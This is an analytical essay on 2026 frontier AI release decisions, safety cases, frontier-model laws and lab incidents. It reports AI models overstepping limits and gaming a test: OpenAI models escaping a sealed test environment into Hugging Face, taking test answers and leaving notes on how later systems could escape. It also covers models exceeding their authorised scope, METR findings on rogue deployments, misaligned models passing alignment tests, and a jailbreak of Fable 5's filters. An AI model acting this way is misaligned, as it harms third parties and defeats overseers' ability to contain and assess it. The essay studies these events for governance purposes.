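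Anthropic's argument depends on how a pause by one company would affect the others. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.6%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 7.8%. That benefit disappears if the pause raises the risk from each of the other four to 2.5%, which could happen if they compete harder or lose access to the fifth company's safety research. The increase is small enough to take seriously, but nobody has measured it, and all five companies can use the same reasoning to justify continuing.

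OpenAI had made a similar exception a year earlier, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

In its policy, Anthropic still recommends the strict rule for the whole industry, under which a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. If every developer had to meet that standard, one that knew too little about its model to make the argument could not release it. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for the nearer thresholds but does not guarantee that it always can.

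### Safety cases

A "strong argument" of this kind is close to a safety case, a method that comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

A safety case has four parts. For a chatbot and biological weapons, they might look like this:

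- Objective: the release will not make it significantly more likely that a novice builds a biological weapon.
- Argument: the model cannot give enough help, or the filters reliably stop it from doing so.
- Evidence: trials with novices, and the results of attacks on the filters.
- Scope: the hosted service with its filters on, but not a version that customers can retrain.

If the novice trials are unclear, the safety case depends entirely on the filters. If nobody has tested the filters properly either, the case fails and the company has no grounds for release. In ordinary testing, by contrast, a release often goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. Requiring a safety case means that missing evidence blocks a release, provided that the person who judges the case is willing to reject it.

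OpenAI moved towards this approach at the end of September 2026, when it published guidelines for training. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because AI systems develop new complexity at each level of capability.

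The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommended that developers keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents do and pause a training run automatically if a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. It also recommended that they track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress, which would make a lack of knowledge about the model a reason to stop.

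The guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to releasing a model or using it inside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted they would be sufficient but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the requirements to the stages that the September guidelines left out. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

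Less than two weeks later OpenAI asked more of the industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it called for a shared rule close to the one Pachocki had suggested. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before each new level of capability, and monitoring would be the first test. OpenAI wants the rule to be shared so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones, which is essentially Anthropic's reason for dropping its own pledge. Both companies now favour a rule that would block a release for lack of knowledge, and both want it to bind their competitors too, which would require a government or an agreement among all the main developers.

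### What the laws require

California passed the first US state law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The EU has the AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same two limits | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
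| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| What developers disclose, and when | A public safety framework, and a public report on each new model no later than its release | Much the same | A framework and a model report for the EU's AI Office, normally no later than release, with public summaries where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
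| Who checks | The Attorney General, while the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The AI Office, which can also test models |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

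Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Published accounts give different effective dates for the Illinois law, so the enacted text is the source for companies to rely on.

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before a release. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also say how far outsiders took part in the assessment. A developer that hardly tested its model can lawfully release the model and report how little testing it did, unless its own framework promised more. The developer may publish this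 report on launch day, so outsiders may have no time to object before the release.

A stricter bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Under the ban, the developer would still have judged the risk first, but a court could have reviewed that judgement afterwards.

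The EU Code comes closest to making ignorance about a model a reason not to release it. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead only if they determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must set their criteria in advance and include a safety margin for uncertainty, so thin evidence should make a release harder to justify. But the company makes this determination itself, and the AI Office may not see the reasoning until launch day. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

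The American laws turn some company promises into legal duties, because a large developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes. This may encourage companies to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and as including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

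A company can have innocent reasons for keeping its legal document separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, since each law has its own definitions. But a regulator will probably find the legal document easier to enforce. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a company can depart from its voluntary policy while still advertising it.

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million Californian fine is less than an hour's revenue, while a fine of 3% of turnover is $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. If waiting for better evidence would delay a launch by a month, a single Californian fine gives the company almost no financial reason to wait. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more.

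The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its arrangements with four outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company would not break the law by releasing a model before the assessors finished.

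### What California may do next

*Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Under SB 53, which is now in force, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they disclose.

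According to Singer and colleagues, whether California's law works will depend on which companies the state decides to cover, how detailed it requires their frameworks to be, and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law a "critical first step" and say more steps should follow.

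The study's verdict is favourable, with some criticism. It discloses that one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Its central point holds despite these ties. "Trust but verify" requires someone who can verify, and a company's framework can be too vague to check.

A week later California turned to laws besides SB 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies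 on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

These are allegations, but Bonta has asked for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A judge could therefore impose conditions on testing that SB 53 does not contain.

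On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for stronger laws, which a group of experts had helped to prepare. Random Lengths News lists the main ones:

- The state, and not the companies, would set minimum safety standards.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- They would report more incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
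- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

SB 813, which was recently signed into law, sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, also recently signed, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The recommendations would treat missing knowledge about a model quite differently than SB 53 does. If a company had to pass an independent test against a state standard before release, an unfinished test would delay the launch, but if it only had to take the test at some point, it could release the model and submit the result later. The legislature would have to specify in the bill which rule applies. The shutdown power is for emergencies, so it would not help against a model whose danger nobody had noticed yet.

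### Disclosure duties, licences or neither

Supporters of disclosure duties argue that governments don't know enough to write detailed safety rules. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A test that a law required in 2024 might be useless by now, but a duty to report which tests a company ran does not go out of date. Disclosure is also a small burden compared with a delayed release, and it produces the evidence lawmakers would need to write a stricter law.

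The weakness of disclosure is that it changes a decision only if somebody can act on it. Customers can choose another product, but the people a misused model might harm usually aren't customers, and under SB 53 they may not be able to read the report until the model is on sale.

Licensing would require someone other than the seller to approve a release. In May 2023, Sam Altman called for this before the US Senate, proposing an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Governments already approve new medicines and aircraft designs. Anthropic's current policy says that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Under such a system, a lack of knowledge about a model would block its release by default, because the developer would have the burden of proof.

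Speed is one difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, far longer than the gap between Anthropic's recent releases. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by approving one analysis for a class of similar models, as Anthropic suggests, and asking for a new one only when a model is clearly more capable.

A harder problem for licensing is that nobody has agreed what evidence is enough. Without a clear standard, a licensing office might approve or refuse every model because it can't justify doing otherwise. Large companies would also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and might help to write the rules in their own favour. These are good arguments against licensing every model. They are weaker against licensing only the few that may have passed a severe threshold, because few small companies can afford to train such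 a model and a mistaken release could do more damage than months of delay.

Opponents of both approaches prefer voluntary agreements and ordinary liability law. They worry about falling behind China and about companies having to comply with the rules of several states and the EU at once. They can also point to Bonta's lawsuit, which shows that a state can act against an AI company under existing general laws.

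Liability has the advantage that nobody has to predict which safeguards will be necessary. But courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The lawsuit also shows how much liability depends on disclosure. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint describes the true extent of OpenAI's violations as unknown, partly because of the company's lack of transparency. If a state attorney general cannot establish what happened inside a company, a private plaintiff has even less chance.

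## Release decisions of 2026

No American law required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model in 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves. Five decisions about their models drew wide attention. In four, a company chose to hold something back, and in the other, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April

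In April Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview and gave the model only to partner organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. *Fable's return and fallout* describes the first partners as companies that maintain critical infrastructure. Members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, had a specific danger in mind, which was that anyone with a credit card could have used the model to attack almost any software. He acknowledges that he is taking Anthropic's word for this, but he finds it credible because the company had demonstrated many bugs, the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating, and a false claim would soon have backfired. The bugs are the strongest of these reasons, since software makers can confirm flaws in their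 own products without trusting Anthropic, but they don't show how easily an amateur could have found more with the model.

Nobody knew how far the model's good behaviour in tests reflected its real aims. Mowshowitz thought a model this capable would struggle to hide a severe problem from so many different tests, but he also thought fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through all of them. In his view, Anthropic had confirmed this with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, compared Mythos Preview to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service examination who writes fine essays on Confucian ethics because he can predict what the examiners want. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, answering similar criticism from MIRI's Nate Soares, said the system card had made it fairly clear that such methods would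 not be enough for a superintelligent model, though he would have preferred blunter wording.

This dispute probably did not affect the decision. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and a perfectly obedient model with the same ability would have been just as useful to criminals.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter essay, reports that an unauthorised group got access to the model despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced it. It also quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

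### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate these.

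Two days later, Amazon warned about Fable 5 after its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

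On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to comply, citing an unspecified national security threat. That evening Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

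Anthropic argued that Amazon had found nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, said Amazon's researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

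Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right test, because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Others can repeat the comparison if they have the prompts. Still, the government's worry was reasonable, because a filter that lets through one request it should block may let through worse ones, and on 12 June nobody could say how many.

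Anthropic says it built in a safety margin. It had set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Amazon's technique got into this margin, but Anthropic says it did not reach the dangerous abilities the margin protects. This argument is persuasive for Amazon's technique but less so for techniques nobody has tried. But the order also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, which the public evidence does not justify. If the government had better evidence, it did not include it in its letter to Anthropic.

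Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily people can find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

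Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The government had thus used export controls to stop a release, which the state laws on frontier models do not allow.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September

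In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it paused many research tasks while it tightened security. On 3 September it released the model but restricted its strongest hacking functions. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed Astra's attacks in the British test and the decline in monitorability, which it could not fully explain.

OpenAI responded to doubt about what Astra could do with a pause and restrictions, but it responded to doubt about how the model reasoned only with a warning in the documents. This difference is partly defensible, because OpenAI can filter hacking requests but has no filter that would make a model's reasoning easier to read. It also had evidence that Astra broke explicit rules less often than Sol. But a risk that a company can't reduce with safeguards is usually a reason to want more evidence before release.

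The UK institute could test the claim about hacking because OpenAI gave it a version of the model without the filters. Customers could not test it because the released model refuses the relevant requests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September

OpenAI called off the release of Astra's successor on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

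This is the clearest of the five cases in which a developer held back a model because of how it behaved, but outsiders know the least about it. OpenAI had released Astra despite its attacks in the British test. Without failure rates for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether it behaved much worse than Astra or OpenAI had become stricter.

OpenAI's stated reason for cancelling the launch is fairly believable, because a company gains little by telling customers that its next product doesn't stay within its limits. But a stricter standard would not be surprising after a summer of incidents, and OpenAI cancelled the launch one day before Altman and five other company heads signed the White House accord.

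### Anthropic's delays, November

On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that described three delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage on training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passages on release and internal use.

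| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse are good enough | The filters fell short of the standard that more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

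The six weeks therefore apply to training, and Amodei gave no date for the end of the pause in releases. Many readers will have learned otherwise, because Johnson reports a six-week delay to a model's public release, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) uses "release" and "training" for the same delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) distinguishes the two. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

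When a company postpones a launch, it keeps the finished model away from the public, but thieves could still steal it and staff could still misuse it. Postponing pretraining avoids those risks too, because the company doesn't have the model yet.

Anthropic had also disclosed the training delay before Amodei's essay, in the filing for its stock market listing, which became public on 26 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, the company said in the filing that it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay adds alignment as a second reason. Both reasons may be true, but the security reason has better support because a company faces legal penalties for false statements in such a filing.

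Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The filing did describe four models that had got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some hacking tests and pausing its riskier training environments.

Other changes suggest that the delay was more than an announcement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it moved earlier. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting a major new training method, it also assesses how the method would affect monitorability. Of the steps in these five cases, this assessment comes closest to requiring that the developer itself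 be able to see into a model before going ahead.

Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that embedded evaluators have received the full employee-like access that companies promised.

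A smaller promise in the essay has the same problem. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt, so the promise depends on where Anthropic draws the line between safety research and research on more capable models.

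### What drove the decisions

| Decision | What outsiders learned | What stayed unknown | What drove it | Could an outsider check the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes only to partners | A 244-page system card | Whether its good behaviour would last | Known hacking ability | Partly, through bugs that software makers confirmed |
| The government suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding | Which other requests could pass the filters | Hacking ability, and doubt about the filters | Anthropic's side mostly, the government's hardly |
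| OpenAI pauses work on Astra, then releases it with restrictions | A system card with unfavourable results | Why Astra had become harder to monitor | Possible hacking ability | Government testers could, customers couldn't |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A brief explanation | How often it misbehaved | Its behaviour in tests | No |
| Anthropic delays training and some releases | An essay and a stock market filing | The original schedule, and what would end the delays | Security, alignment and weak filters | Perhaps evaluators inside the company |

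Hacking ability was the main reason in the first three cases. No one held back a model in any of the five cases because its developer had published too little, partly because both companies publish long system cards. This also fits the companies' incentives, since a company that wants to disclose more can write more without delaying a launch.

Developers' limited understanding of their models influenced release decisions somewhat, but less than one would expect from the argument for caution about capable, opaque models. Companies acted mostly on dangers they had found. The main exception was OpenAI's doubt about Astra's hacking ability, and the company had a rule for handling that uncertainty. It had no comparable rule for a decline in monitorability. A published limit might have changed the outcome, because OpenAI would have had to either stop or explain publicly why it was going ahead.

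### Is withholding a form of marketing?

Claiming that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which appeared the day after Fable 5's launch, predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Tech Trenches makes that accusation at length. It traces warnings from GPT-2 to the November delays and observes that each one in 2026 came shortly before or after a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the November essay appeared, eleven days after they started trading.

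The timing is weak evidence, and the author partly concedes this when he says he can't prove anyone planned it. Anthropic launches models so often that almost any statement will fall close to a launch. If launches come 30 days apart, two thirds of dates are within ten days of one, even before counting financing events. The rise in the share price is also ambiguous, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the end of that day, and some funds had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote.

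The marketing theory is more plausible for warnings that flatter the product, such as a claim that a model finds flaws experts missed, than for warnings that a model doesn't stay within its limits. It therefore fits Mythos Preview much better than GPT-6.1. It fits Fable 5 badly, because in June Anthropic told the government and the public that the reported abilities were ordinary. Anthropic's claims of danger and of ordinary abilities are compatible, since the first is about a model without safeguards and the second is about what Amazon got from a model with them. The difference between the claims doesn't by itself show, as a cynic could argue, that Anthropic stresses danger when this helps and plays it down when it hurts.

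Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview could be both good advertising and true. The confirmed bugs are evidence of the danger whatever the company's motives were, and Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales between April and June.

Tech Trenches has better evidence that Anthropic's public and private positions differ. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Six weeks later Amodei publicly called for a regulator that could block models much more readily. The discrepancy is a reason to read Anthropic's bills closely, though it has little bearing on how dangerous a particular model is.

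### Computing supply and favoured partners

A company may also hold back a large model because it doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone. Some evidence supports this. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then had to pay with usage credits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company will need more.

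Limited computing capacity may well have made it easier for Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public. But a company whose only problem is a shortage of capacity can raise its price or ration use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose partners who repair critical software. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much spare capacity it had in April, but it is unlikely to do so because competitors also want that information.

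A more serious complaint is that early access favoured large companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could repair their own products and learn to use the strongest hacking model available while smaller competitors waited. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. The counterargument is that when a large software maker repairs its products, it protects everyone who uses them, including small firms. That is a good reason to include the largest companies first, though much essential software comes from small teams and volunteers who need the same help.

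The partners have at least not simply protected one another's interests. Amazon's warning led to the suspension of a product in which Amazon had a financial interest. But when the government eased its order in late June, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign partners did, although attackers can exploit foreign software just as easily. If Anthropic published its criteria for choosing partners, outsiders could at least judge whether it applied them fairly.

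### What these cases leave out

All five decisions became well known because someone held a model back or withdrew it. They can't show how often companies had similar doubts but released a model anyway, because such decisions are rarely reported. Anthropic alone released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between July and November without a comparable dispute. The cases also don't show how much harm the delays prevented, because nobody can observe the attacks that an earlier public release of Mythos Preview would have made possible.

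Two companies are a poor sample of the industry, particularly when both publish more about safety than most. KTVU's list includes a case from Google. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incident, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

xAI's launch of Grok 4 without a system card, in July 2025, shows how a release can look when the developer publishes almost nothing. Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, and xAI changed the model's instructions. Anyone could spot that flaw by watching the model search. Users had no such way to find out whether Grok 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, and they waited six weeks for the card.

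## Keeping a model inside the company, or publishing its weights

Users of Grok 4 could at least try the model while they waited for its system card. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and they often have no document about it either. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can examine the model for as long as they like, but they may never learn how the company tested it.

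### What internal use prevents

Keeping a model inside the company works best against misuse by the public, because criminals can't use it. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for this reason. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports, citing one source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to give it only to a few companies. So no rival's public launch immediately undid the benefit of Anthropic's caution, whereas replications of GPT-2 had threatened to undo the benefit of withholding that model in 2019.

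But a company that withholds a model usually still uses it. Staff have it write code, run experiments and produce training data, and for this work it may get access to the company's computers and to the training of its own successor, which customers' copies don't have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could do AI research for the company and gather resources without anyone noticing. Or an obedient model could speed up research so much that the company gains enormous power before governments realise it.

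METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before launch is standard for products that mainly endanger their buyers. Crash tests protect a car's future drivers, but an AI model can do harm before it has any customers.

In February and March 2026, METR examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), looked at AI agents that the companies themselves used. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without people's knowledge. METR did not claim that the agents could have kept such a deployment going against a determined effort to stop them.

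Companies may also have weaker safeguards for internal use than for public use. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. Chan and Manning have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are probably well informed, but outsiders can't easily check how often this happens.

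### The Hugging Face break-in

This danger became real in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's researchers had switched off many usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sealed test environment to keep them off the internet. The Korea Times opinion column *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026) says the models got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software and took the test answers from Hugging Face's database. The breach went unnoticed for days, and one model reportedly left notes on how later AI systems could escape more easily.

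The column argues that the models had not cheated from their own point of view, because they had broken no explicit rule and had found an efficient way to do their task. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the incident misalignment. If alignment means doing what people intend, Axios is right even if the models had no ill will, because OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the problems, and stolen answers can't show that.

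OpenAI ran the test on a model with its safeguards off. Developers need such versions to measure dangerous abilities, so this is a normal condition inside a company, though defenders of OpenAI could call the test unrepresentative because customers never get them. Withholding the unreleased model would not have prevented the harm to another company, which had no say in the test and no system card to warn it.

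### How far ahead the internal models are

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which gave outsiders their best view of the gap between internal and public models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. It had described Model 2 in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models the company doesn't intend to release.

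METR compared the models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to compare the best model available to most Anthropic staff with the best public one, day by day from late February to late September. He calculated an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 if the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable are included. This is his own calculation, not a METR finding. A 5-point gap is a lead of four months if the index rises by 15 points a year, or two months if it rises by 30.

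METR also found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, but the two figures can both be right. If half of the work on a new model became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the whole would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

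The acceleration is hard to see from outside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Evidence from the internal models rules this out. An outsider could therefore have tested every public model perfectly and still missed the acceleration, one of the most important facts about AI in 2026.

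METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

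That is a better reason for secrecy than most, because an explanation of what doubles the speed of research would help a rival. But secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially, and the redactions cover some very important claims. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on this.

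METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day, accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public got this second opinion almost four months after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had trained two more models.

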